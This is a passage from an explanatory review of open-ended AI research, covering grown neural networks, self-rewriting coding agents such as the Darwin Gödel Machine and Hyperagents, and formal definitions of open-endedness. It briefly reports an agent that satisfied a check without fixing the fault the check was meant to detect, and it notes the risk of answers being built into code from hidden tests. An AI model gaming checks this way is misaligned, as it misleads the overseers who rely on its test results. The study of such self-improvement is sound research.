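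With 8,128 separate numbers, a designer could choose each weight independently, but 370 parameters can produce only weights that follow some pattern. This restriction helps if the task has a matching pattern and hurts if the task needs many unrelated exceptions.

In practice, Najarro and colleagues did not achieve this saving in two control tasks, because the rules were larger than the networks they grew. A rule with 162 parameters grew a network of 10 nodes and 33 connections that balanced a pole on a cart, scoring 500 out of 500 in each of 100 attempts. A rule with 868 parameters grew a network of 16 nodes and 78 connections to land a simulated spacecraft. This network averaged 116 points, short of the 200 that count as a solution, and its scores varied widely.

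A second version used gradient descent instead of evolution, with rules of about 11,000 parameters. The network began with inputs connected directly to outputs and gained a node every second step. The researchers trained a separate rule for each number of growth steps.

| Growth steps | Pole balancing: nodes | Pole balancing: score | Landing: nodes | Landing: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 123 | 13 | 24 |
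| 12 | 13 | 257 | 19 | 68 |
| 24 | 19 | 334 | 25 | 100 |
| 48 | 31 | 500 | 37 | 130 |
| 64 | 39 | 500 | 45 | 112 |
| 128 | 71 | 500 | 77 | 110 |

Growth helped at first. After 48 steps, the pole balancer had reached the maximum score, so adding nodes could not improve it further. The lander had room to improve, but its score fell, perhaps because the larger networks needed more training and every version got the same amount. Najarro and colleagues suggest that the networks also could not make use of the new nodes because the method connects them so simply.

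Growth rules are hard to train because a small change in the rule can alter everything that grows from it. Risi (2021), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence is Self-Organizing and Self-Assembling*, points out that nobody can calculate the result of such a rule without running it. Evolutionary search often gets stuck, while gradient descent must track every growth step and soon runs short of memory. However, a grown structure may be easier to repair. Risi's group trained a rule to grow a moving caterpillar in Minecraft, and when they cut it in half, it grew back. But people had chosen the caterpillar as the target, so the rule had not discovered a new design.

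### Growth during an agent's life

The first neural developmental programs finished growing a network before the agent acted, so the agent's experience had no effect on the network's structure. In *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks*, Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) let connections form and disappear while the agent acts. The states of nodes and connections depend on the network's activity and the rewards it receives, and these states set the probability that a connection will form or disappear.

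One test was a row of five cells with food at one end, and the food could occasionally switch ends. In one agent, new connections formed to the output that moved it towards the food, while connections to the opposite output disappeared. Versions that could rewire themselves had higher average scores than versions that could change only their weights. On pole balancing, the versions that could not rewire failed completely. But rewiring brought no significant benefit in swinging up a double pendulum, and it lowered the average score when the network started fully connected.

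The rule with rewiring had 1,854 parameters and the one without it had 1,468, so some of the benefit could have come from the extra parameters rather than from rewiring.

Plantec and colleagues also tried adding a period of development before the agent began its task. For 100 steps, a small trained generator sent random signals to the input nodes, loosely imitating the spontaneous activity of developing brains. Agents that went through this period balanced a pole well on their first attempt, whereas those that did not usually had to learn over several attempts.

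The networks changed mostly during a short early period and hardly at all afterward. The number of nodes was fixed at 32 or 64, so the environment could influence which connections formed but could not add nodes.

### Grown and fixed networks in 2026

Plantec and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their networks did not yet perform as well as standard ones. These methods are still most clearly useful where gradient descent is unavailable or works poorly. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also considers evolved networks productive in those cases.

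*The Cost of Becoming* (2026) compares three ways of producing a robot controller from a genome: reading it directly, calculating it in one step, and growing it over time. The genome and the finished controller each have 34 numbers in all three cases, so size cannot explain the differences. Growth produced more varied robots, but small changes to a genome were less likely to have small effects, and combining two genomes was less reliable. The added variety gives evolution more designs to select from, but the other two results make it harder to improve a good design gradually.

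*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) studies 50,000 grown networks whose connections change with activity. The effect of these changes depended mainly on how the learning settings interacted with each network's structure, so no single setting suited every network. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026), a small evolved network generated the connections of a controller at successive ages. The controller kept performing a visual task as its structure changed, while controllers optimised for one age generally failed at others. A growing network therefore has to keep its existing abilities as well as gain new ones.

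These results give some evidence that growth can produce variety and keep a changing controller working, but they do not show that a grown network outperforms a well-trained fixed one on a difficult task.

### Can growth continue without evolution?

NEAT and most neural developmental programs rely on an evolutionary algorithm. In *On the Potential for Open-Endedness in Neural Networks* (2019), Nicholas Guttenberg, Nathaniel Virgo and Alexandra Penn consider whether networks trained by other means could also be open-ended. They identify three barriers in artificial evolution: diversity collapses, complexity stops increasing, and new kinds of individual fail to form. They argue that machine learning has counterparts to all three, and that researchers can adapt the remedies found in evolutionary work.

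The first barrier has a counterpart in networks that generate images. Such a network may settle on a few kinds of picture that satisfy its training goal and stop producing others, much as an evolving population may converge on one design. The second barrier arises whenever a network masters a fixed task, because nothing then rewards further complexity. Training two networks against each other can help, since each gives the other a harder problem as it improves.

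The argument makes it plausible that open-endedness doesn't require an evolutionary algorithm, but it doesn't show that any network has achieved open-endedness. The gradient-trained version from Najarro and colleagues shows that a network can grow without evolution, but people chose the number of growth steps. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (Gregor and Besse, 2021) proposes an AI-generating algorithm in which small networks on a grid can overwrite their neighbours, so reproduction would have to arise within the world itself.

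### Telling ability from size

A network can grow without becoming more capable. NEAT's mutations add nodes and connections but never delete them, so its networks tend to get larger even when the additions are useless. One check is to compare the growth with a control. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) compares real runs with sham ones and reports that genome complexity diverged between them. The result is preliminary, with four random starting points per test, and a more complex genome does not necessarily make an agent more capable.

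Other controls test ability directly. Suppose a network grows from 10 nodes to 40 during training, and its score rises from 50 to 80. The rise could have come from the new nodes, from adding them gradually, or from the extra training.

| Control | Score | Likely explanation for the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30 new nodes | Stays at 80 | Extra training improved the original nodes |
| Give a fixed 40-node network the same training | 80 | Size and training account for it, without gradual growth |
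| Give a fixed 40-node network the same training | 60 | Growing gradually helped |

Removing a node does not always show clearly whether it matters. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, some controllers benefited from nodes that appeared late, while others worked just as well without them. If two nodes do the same job, removing either one alone may make no difference, even if removing both would ruin the network. A node may also have mattered only during learning. Researchers therefore need to remove nodes in groups and at different stages, as well as one at a time at the end.

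To compare a self-growing network fairly with a fixed one, researchers have to match the number of nodes and connections and the computation spent on training. An evolutionary algorithm may test thousands of networks before it finds a good one, so a fair comparison would give the fixed network the same total computation. The number of parameters in the growth rule also matters, as Plantec and colleagues' experiment with rules of unequal size shows.

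When growth stops, moving the system to a richer environment can show what was holding it back. If useful growth resumes, the old environment was probably the limit, as it was for the original POET. If it does not, the limit may be in the system itself. The invented rule about neighbours would stop at six nodes in any environment because it does not respond to its environment. Plantec and colleagues' networks could rewire themselves in new surroundings but could not add nodes. NEAT could keep adding hidden nodes, but not a sensor for something its designers had left out.

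Researchers would need to apply the same controls to any new growth, since a network can grow in a new environment without using its new parts. Even a network that passed all these controls might only be doing more of what it did before, like the maze agent with more and more memory.

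## The Darwin Gödel Machine and other agents that rewrite their own code

NEAT and the neural developmental programs could change a network's structure but not the program that made the changes. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that controls the rewriting. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

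While a Gödel machine works on its tasks, it also searches for proofs that changing its own code would raise its expected utility, the average reward it can expect. It makes a change only after finding such a proof. The design has remained impractical because a proof needs an exact description of everything that affects the outcome. For an agent built on a large language model, that would include the billions of numbers inside the model and whatever tasks people give it later. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. A tool designed for one set-up may hinder the agent in another, so in practice the only way to find out whether it helps is to try it.

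Some earlier programs modified themselves without first proving that the changes would help. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s. EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as code that it could edit, but it relied on its user to discard the unproductive ones. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm undid self-modifications that had not led to a lasting rise in the rate of reward. Programs of this period had to search through low-level code or network weights, where few changes do anything useful. A language model can propose changes that look sensible enough to be worth testing.

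### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and edit software. The code around the model contains the agent's instructions, its tools and the order in which it does things. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing whole files or overwriting them. The system then repeats five steps:

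1. It picks a parent from the archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the suggestion on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

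The fifth step is a minimal criterion, like the one in Chromaria. It keeps mediocre agents available as stepping stones.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. For an agent with score α, from 0 to 1, and n working children, the system calculates a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and then divides it by the total weight of all the agents. In an invented archive of three agents, the chances would be:

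| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 77% |
| B | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 15% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 7% |

B is as good as A but only a fifth as likely to be chosen, because the system has already built on B four times. C's chance is small but never falls to zero.

The agents cannot alter this rule, the tests, the language model, or the step in which o1 suggests an improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits and did the test tasks on one benchmark, while o3-mini did the test tasks on the other. In Ashby's terms, the rule that turns one archive into the next stays fixed while the agents change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite the scripts that train its language model, which they did not attempt because of the cost and complexity.

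### Results, tasks and cost

The first benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of reported problems in real Python software. An agent has to change the code so that it passes tests the agent cannot see. The second, Polyglot, has smaller exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The strongest open-source agent that SWE-bench's organisers had checked by then used the same language model and solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks.

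Testing is expensive, so most agents were tested on only part of each benchmark. Every child agent attempted 10 tasks, and the more promising ones attempted another 50. On SWE-bench, an agent went on to 140 more if it had solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two. The 50.0% is therefore a score on 200 tasks, 60 of which had already been used to choose the agent. The tasks also come from only three software projects, with the first 60 from Django and Sphinx and the other 140 from Django and astropy.

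On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38.0% of the tasks used during the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent solved about 14% of both.

A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot.

Many of the changes would be familiar to a software engineer. The agents gave themselves a tool that shows selected lines of a file and replaces specific text, so they no longer had to overwrite the whole file. One agent added a check for solutions that were empty or changed only test files, and when a solution failed the check, the agent tried again, up to three times. Others made several attempts at a task and asked a language model to choose the best.

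Some of these changes give the model more chances at each task. Zhang and colleagues say that the better agents cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. A useful control would give the first agent the same computation per task, for example by letting it make several attempts and pick one. This would separate the effect of better tools from the effect of more attempts.

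The researchers also moved the best agents to other language models and to the other benchmark.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
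| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench learned something general about editing code, while the agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well. The Polyglot agent's changes helped o3-mini a great deal but did almost nothing for the two Claude models, so those changes may have mainly compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

### Removing self-modification and the archive

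Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. In one, the first agent wrote all the edits, so agents became better at the tasks but never used their improvements to edit themselves. Another kept only the latest working agent. The third kept the archive but always chose the best-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
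|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did worst because one bad edit hindered every later agent. In the complete system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

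Self-modification also seems to have helped the agents produce usable child agents. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent wrote all the edits.

These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, the complete system cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench as either the version without self-modification or the one without an archive, each of which cost about $10,000. Second, the researchers report repeated runs only for the complete system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The gap between the complete system and the version without an archive is too large to dismiss, but a gap of about 10 points between single runs is weaker evidence.

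### How luck can look like progress

A fall like the one from 38.0% to 30.7% on Polyglot is common when researchers choose the best of many noisy scores. Suppose there are 80 variants, all equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving any given task. If each variant attempts 60 tasks, the standard error, or typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

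or about 6.5 percentage points. About two-thirds of the variants will score between 43% and 57%. The best of 80 such scores is on average about 2.4 standard errors above the true value, so the winner is expected to score about 66%. Researchers who reported this figure would be claiming a gain of 16 points over a variant that is exactly as good.

Fresh tasks correct the error, because luck on the first 60 tasks does not carry over to new ones.

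| Tasks used to score the winner | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The 60 tasks that selected it | 66% |
| The same 60 and 140 new ones | 55% |
| 200 new tasks | 50% |

With 200 new tasks, the standard error is also smaller, at about 3.5 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench score is based on the kind of mixture shown in the middle row, so it may still include some luck. A retest also loses its value if researchers use it to select variants again. If they gave the top five variants the same 200 new tasks and reported the highest score, they could expect about 54%.

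The example assumes that each variant's luck is independent of the others'. Related agents tend to solve the same tasks, which reduces the problem. If all 80 variants always solved the same 30 tasks and always failed the other 30, each would score 50%, and none would come out ahead by luck.

Luck cannot explain the main result. If the agents had never improved and all 80 had a true score of 20%, the best would be expected to score about 33% on 60 tasks, and about 24% once another 140 tasks were included. The observed 50.0% is far higher, but the 23.0% reached without an archive is close to what luck alone would produce.

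Noise also misdirects the search. An agent with a lucky score becomes a parent more often than its ability warrants, and this problem is worst in a system that always picks the top scorer. That may partly explain why the version that did so performed worse than the complete system, which spreads its attempts over many agents.

### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

New tasks help only if their tests are correct. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, was meant to contain only solvable tasks, and people had checked each one. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure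 of coding ability, and in September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

Zhang and colleagues had already thought that SWE-bench was probably in language models' training data, and they chose Polyglot partly because it was less likely to be. Contamination affects their before-and-after comparison less than it affects the scores, because the first and last agents use the same language model. It could still contribute to the gain, because an agent that makes several attempts gives its model more chances to reproduce a published fix from its training data.

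Faulty tests could also mislead the improvement process. When o1 suggests a change, it reads the agent's failed attempt, the hidden tests and their results. If a faulty test has rejected a correct solution, o1 will look for a weakness that does not exist. Access to the tests could also have let the system build answers into an agent's code, although the researchers checked the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this. In at least one reported case, however, an agent satisfied a check without fixing the fault it was meant to detect.

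### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

In the original system, people wrote the instructions o1 follows to find an improvement. The design also relies on the assumption that as an agent gets better at its tasks, it will get better at modifying itself. This is plausible when the tasks involve programming, but an agent that learned to write better poems would not necessarily be better at editing its own code.

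*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) addresses both problems with a program that has two parts. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent edits the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent is told little more than to modify any part of the code, and it can read the archive and the results of earlier tests. The language model, the tests and the total number of rounds stay fixed, as does the method for selecting parents in the main experiments.

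The new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, about as much as the original, without instructions designed for coding. The researchers also tried two tasks outside coding. In one, the agent read research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In the other, it wrote the reward formula for training a simulated four-legged robot. It practised by writing formulas for walking forward, and was then tested on writing one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible.

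The researchers ran each version five times and report the median score on tasks that the search had not used.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Original with instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
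| Complete hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros in the paper column are misleading because the first agent failed by not giving its answers in the required format. Random guesses in the right format would be correct about half the time, so much of the rise to 0.710 came from learning how to submit an answer. An existing AI reviewer designed by people, which scored 0.630, is a better comparison.

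In both tasks, the difference between the complete system and the version with hand-rewritten instructions is not statistically significant. The main benefit so far is that nobody has to rewrite the instructions for each new kind of task. Most of the hyperagents' formulas made the robot jump, while those from the other system often only made it stand tall.

The meta agents built tools to track their work. One wrote a program that recorded scores over time and calculated whether they were still rising. Another kept notes on what had worked. After a change made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers and judge only 52% correctly, the agent attributed this to overcorrection in its notes and wrote stricter criteria that rejected borderline papers. In another case, a meta agent noticed that its reviewer was accepting 99% of papers, and accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after the correction.

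In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the system rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The average score over the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the system's rule, and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. None of these differences is statistically significant. In every run, the system arrived at a version of a well-known formula that balances choosing options with good scores against choosing options that have been tried less.

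In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to optimisers, which are programs that search for the best solution to a numerical problem. Their optimisers include a neural network that learns to steer the search. One agent edits the optimiser's code, while a second edits both the first agent's instructions and its own.

Yu and colleagues score an optimiser by the share of the possible improvement it achieves, so that they can compare results across different problems. For example, if a search starts with an error of 100, the best possible error is 0 and the search ends at 20, the score is 0.8. They report a "performance leap" of 121.7%, 114.7% and 104.3% over existing methods on three kinds of problem, which probably means the new score divided by the old one. Their system is a step towards designing learning methods automatically, but again the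 agents cannot edit the language model or the scoring formula.

### Group-Evolving Agents: sharing experience

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, only an agent's descendants inherit a useful tool it invents. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets agents learn from one another's records. In each round, the system picks two parents. Each parent reads the changes both have made to their code and a failed attempt by each, including its log and result. Each parent then produces one child.

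The system ranks possible parents by their score multiplied by the square root of their novelty. As in Enhanced POET, an agent's novelty is its average distance from the nearest few agents, here four. The distance between two agents ranges from 0 if they solved exactly the same tasks to 1 if they solved none in common. An agent with a score of 50% and a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so it ranks above an agent with a score of 60% and a novelty of 0.04, which gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

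Weng and colleagues compared the group method with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. Both cost about $13,000 per run on SWE-bench. The group method scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 68.3%. Its best SWE-bench agent drew on 17 earlier agents and had eight of the nine tools that the researchers identified as most important. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent drew on nine earlier agents and had five of those tools. The four it lacked had appeared in other branches.

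The rise in each method's score over time is harder to interpret because the researchers changed models partway through. They began with Claude Haiku 4.5 and switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the SWE-bench rounds and the second half of the Polyglot rounds. Part of the group method's rise from 20.0% to 71.0% may therefore have come from the new model. The switch applied to both methods, so it does not by itself explain the difference between their scores.

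The two headline scores on SWE-bench may also come from different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% matches 34 of 60 tasks but no whole number of tasks out of 500, while 71.0% matches 355 of 500 but no whole number out of 60. Comparing the third-best agents is fairer, because both of their scores match a set of 60 tasks. The group method's agent scored 63.3% (38 tasks) and the other method's scored 48.3% (29 tasks). The difference still favours sharing, but its standard error is about 9 points, and selection has influenced both scores.

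Another experiment measured how quickly each method repaired a fault that the researchers had put into an agent's code. The group method took 1.4 rounds on average, and the other method took 5.0. But the faulty agent in the group could read a working agent's records, while the other agent had to find the fault alone. The result confirms that access to a working example helps, which is the point of the group method, but it does not show that the group's agents are better at finding faults.

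### Does improvement compound?

Improvement compounds if a better agent is also better at making the next improvement. The comparison with fixed editing gives some evidence of this, because agents that used their improvements to edit themselves improved more than agents edited only by the first agent.

*Hyperagents* includes a more direct test, using a measure called improvement@k. A meta agent is kept fixed and gets k rounds to produce better task agents. The researchers choose the best task agent on one set of tasks, then measure how much higher it scores than the initial task agent on a separate set. They used k = 50 and had the task agents grade solutions to mathematics olympiad problems, which was a new task for the system.

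| Parts taken from earlier runs | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit in mathematics came from the meta agents, which had improved while working on papers and robots. This is good evidence that a system can learn a general skill of making improvements. But as with the papers, the first agent scored zero because its answers had the wrong format. The experienced meta agents may have gained much of their advantage by fixing the format sooner.

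A longer test suggests that the advantage was mostly a head start. This time the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds. Systems that started with experienced agents reached 0.640 and those that started from nothing reached 0.610, which is not a statistically significant difference. If improvement had been compounding strongly, the experienced systems should have pulled further ahead.

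The gain was smaller when the researchers started from a good grader designed by people. Accuracy on the full set of problems rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds, and they do not claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating improvement. They suggest that the fixed tasks and tests may be responsible. The fixed language model is another likely limit, because better tools and instructions only help an agent use the abilities its model already has. Ren and colleagues distinguish between improving the model itself and improving the code around it, and the systems here improve only the code.

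Self-improvement can level off even when each improvement helps produce the next. Suppose the first round of self-modification adds 10 units of ability, and every later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each round instead adds 90% as much as the last, the limit is 100. For ability to grow without limit, the gains must either not shrink or shrink slowly enough that their total has no upper bound.

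Recursive, a company that launched in May 2026, aims to build AI that keeps improving itself. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that current feedback loops are too weak to sustain themselves. The levelling-off in *Hyperagents* fits their judgement, but the system in that paper could not change its language model or its tasks, so the result is weak evidence about a system that could change both.

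A stronger test would take meta agents from several points in a long run, such as rounds 0, 100, 200 and 300. Each would start with the same task agent, already able to answer in the right format, and get the same budget and a set of new tasks. If each meta agent improved the task agent more than the one before, the system would still be getting better at improving itself. If the gains rose at first and then leveled off, the researchers could try a stronger language model or harder tasks to find out whether the model or the tasks had limited them.

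## Two formal definitions of open-endedness and what they let through

Each measure described so far suits one kind of system. Activity statistics need a population whose components can persist, ANNECS needs learners and courses, and the scores of self-editing agents need a fixed set of tasks. A general definition would cover more kinds of system and exclude those that only look inventive. A 2024 definition is based on what an observer can predict, and one from June 2026 is based on how much an agent must know to keep earning more.

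### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds its sequence of artifacts both novel and learnable. Its informal example is a research student reading another laboratory's papers. The papers are novel if, given what she knows now, there is always a more surprising one further ahead. They are learnable if reading the earlier papers helps her predict the later ones.

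In the formal version, the observer has seen the artifacts up to time t and predicts the artifact at a later time T. A loss function measures how wrong the prediction is. Chance may affect the artifacts, so the definition uses the average loss, L(t,T). The two conditions are:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with L(t,T′) > L(t,T).
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, L(t′,T) < L(t,T).

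Novelty requires that, if an observer stops learning at time t, any later artifact is eventually followed by one she finds harder to predict. Learnability requires that each extra observation reduce an observer's error in predicting the same artifact.

Hughes and colleagues use two noisy televisions to show why the definition needs both conditions. One shows random noise that always follows the same distribution. To put numbers on it, suppose each frame is a single brightness value that varies around an unknown average with a variance of 1, and the observer predicts the average of the frames so far. Her mean squared error is then

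L(t,T) = 1 + 1/t

This is 2 after one frame, 1.1 after ten and 1.01 after a hundred, so the television is learnable. But T does not appear on the right-hand side, so every later frame is equally hard to predict and the television is not novel.

Someone keeps switching the other television to a random channel, and each channel has an unrelated distribution. The observer may be surprised at every switch, but she can't learn anything about the next channel from those she has already watched. Her error in predicting a frame on a future channel stays the same until that channel comes on, so this television is not learnable.

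### Which systems count as open-ended

Hughes and colleagues say that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, meets the definition. Its artifacts are the successive strategies it learned by playing against itself. These were novel to expert players because they included winning moves that a professional would rarely have chosen. They were also learnable, since people who studied the program's games improved their results against it. But AlphaGo's open-endedness is narrow because it can only play Go.

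Whether the program counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. An oracle who knew the perfect strategy, and predicted only how each version would fare against it, would find no version novel. An average player would find the program novel early on, but its play would eventually become too unusual for the player to learn anything from it.

No observer can watch forever, so the definition allows for a time horizon, τ. A system is finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions for times before τ, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them however large τ becomes. Hughes and colleagues put AdA's horizon at about one month of training, after which its new abilities began to level off. They attribute the leveling off to limits in the range of tasks and the size of the network. POET also counts as open-ended until its walkers can cross every kind of ground its generator can make.

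The novelty condition cannot hold exactly in the finite version. If T′ must also come before τ, the condition always fails for the last artifact, because nothing comes after it. A researcher would have to use a looser condition, such as requiring the loss to keep rising over most of the period.

A foundation model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset, for the same reason that the first television is not. People may still experience it as open-ended because they cannot remember enough. Hughes and colleagues compare this to reading Wikipedia in order of difficulty. New articles keep surprising the reader, and earlier ones help her understand them, until her memory is full. Once she has forgotten what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule becomes harder to understand, and further reading no longer reduces her error.

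This verdict on foundation models applies only to a fixed model on its own. Hughes and colleagues accept that developers retrain models on new data, and that a model might recombine ideas without end if something outside it checked the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine combines a fixed language model with external tests, so the verdict does not settle whether that system is open-ended.

All of these verdicts rest on verbal argument. Hughes and colleagues did not calculate a loss for AlphaGo, AdA or POET, and they inferred their horizon for AdA from the plateau in its published results.

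### A random walk meets both conditions

The definition excludes both televisions, but it admits a random walk, which is hardly more interesting. The following calculation does not come from the paper. Suppose a point starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each time step, depending on a fair coin flip. The artifact at time T is the point's position, and the observer's loss is the squared error of her forecast.

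At time t, the best forecast of any later position is the current one, because the steps still to come average zero. The forecast will be wrong by the sum of those T − t steps. Each has a variance of 1, and they are independent, so the variances add up:

L(t,T) = T − t

| Last position seen | Error for step 20 | Error for step 30 | Error for step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Step 15 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
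| Step 19 | 1 | 11 | 21 |

The walk is novel because the error grows along each row, and learnable because the error shrinks down each column. Both properties hold for all times, so a sequence of coin tosses is infinitely open-ended for this observer, whereas AdA was open-ended for a month.

The walk passes because the learnability condition does not distinguish between learning how a system works and having a more recent observation of its position. The observer knew the rule from the start and never improved her method of forecasting. A more intelligent observer would do no better, because the forecast is already the best possible.

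The compression version of the definition, in the paper's appendix, does not exclude the walk either. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of bits, and the string's length replaces the loss. With an ideal code, the position one step ahead takes 1 bit on average, two steps ahead 1.5 bits and three steps ahead about 1.8 bits. The length grows with distance into the future and shrinks as the observer sees more of the walk, so both conditions hold again.

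The paper's appendices do not discuss random walks, but the paper suggests two possible replies. One is that the observer's choice of loss determines what counts as interesting. For Hughes and colleagues, the interesting parts of an artifact are the features that the observer has decided are useful to learn about. An observer who cared only about the direction of the latest step would always forecast zero. Her average squared error would be 1 for every t and T, so the walk would be neither novel nor learnable for her.

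One problem with this reply is that the paper requires the observer to fix her loss before she knows anything about the system, so she cannot switch to another after finding that the walk passes. Squared error is also an ordinary choice, which a researcher might well make when predicting the size of a population or the length of a genome. If the observer has to choose a loss that excludes dull systems, then what counts as open-ended depends mostly on that choice rather than on the formal definition.

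The other reply concerns aleatoric uncertainty, the error from chance that no learning could remove. Hughes and colleagues say that averaging deals with it in principle. That works for the first television, where chance adds the same amount to every frame, but in the walk the effects of chance accumulate. In practice, they suggest subtracting an estimate of this uncertainty from the loss. For an observer at time t who knows that the coin is fair, the loss and the estimate are both T − t. The difference is always zero, so the walk fails both conditions.

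Subtraction is therefore the better answer, but it changes the definition and requires the observer to know how much of her error is due to chance. With an unfamiliar system, that is often what she is trying to find out. Subtraction could also remove too much, since evolution's inventions depend partly on random mutations that nobody could have predicted.

### What a finite run can check

Both conditions apply to all times, so no finite run can confirm them. A run can count against learnability if extra observations fail to reduce the error for some artifact. Novelty is harder to test because it requires only that a less predictable artifact appear eventually. A system that has produced nothing surprising for a year could still satisfy the condition by producing something surprising later.

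Even L(t,T) is difficult to measure, because it is an average over possible outcomes. Hughes and colleagues note that an observer could estimate it from identical copies of the system. This is possible for a computer program that a laboratory can run many times, but not for life on Earth.

They also propose a weaker version of learnability, in which the loss only has to be unlikely to rise as the observer sees more. They suggest that, in practice, the observer could be a person, a forecasting model that learns as the artifacts arrive, or a large language model. Several research groups have tried the last option, using models already trained on human images and text.

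### An image model as the observer

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses an image model to identify artificial worlds that stay interesting. The method, ASAL, mainly uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the internet. CLIP turns each frame of a simulation into a list of numbers, and ASAL counts two frames as similar when their lists are similar. ASAL compares each frame with the most similar earlier one and searches for simulations in which this similarity is low on average.

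Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, turn the measure round so that a higher score means more novelty:

score at time T = 1 − max ⟨v(T), v(T′)⟩ over all T′ < T

The angle brackets stand for the similarity of two lists, which is 1 for identical frames. If the fourth frame has similarities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90 to the first three, its score is 0.05.

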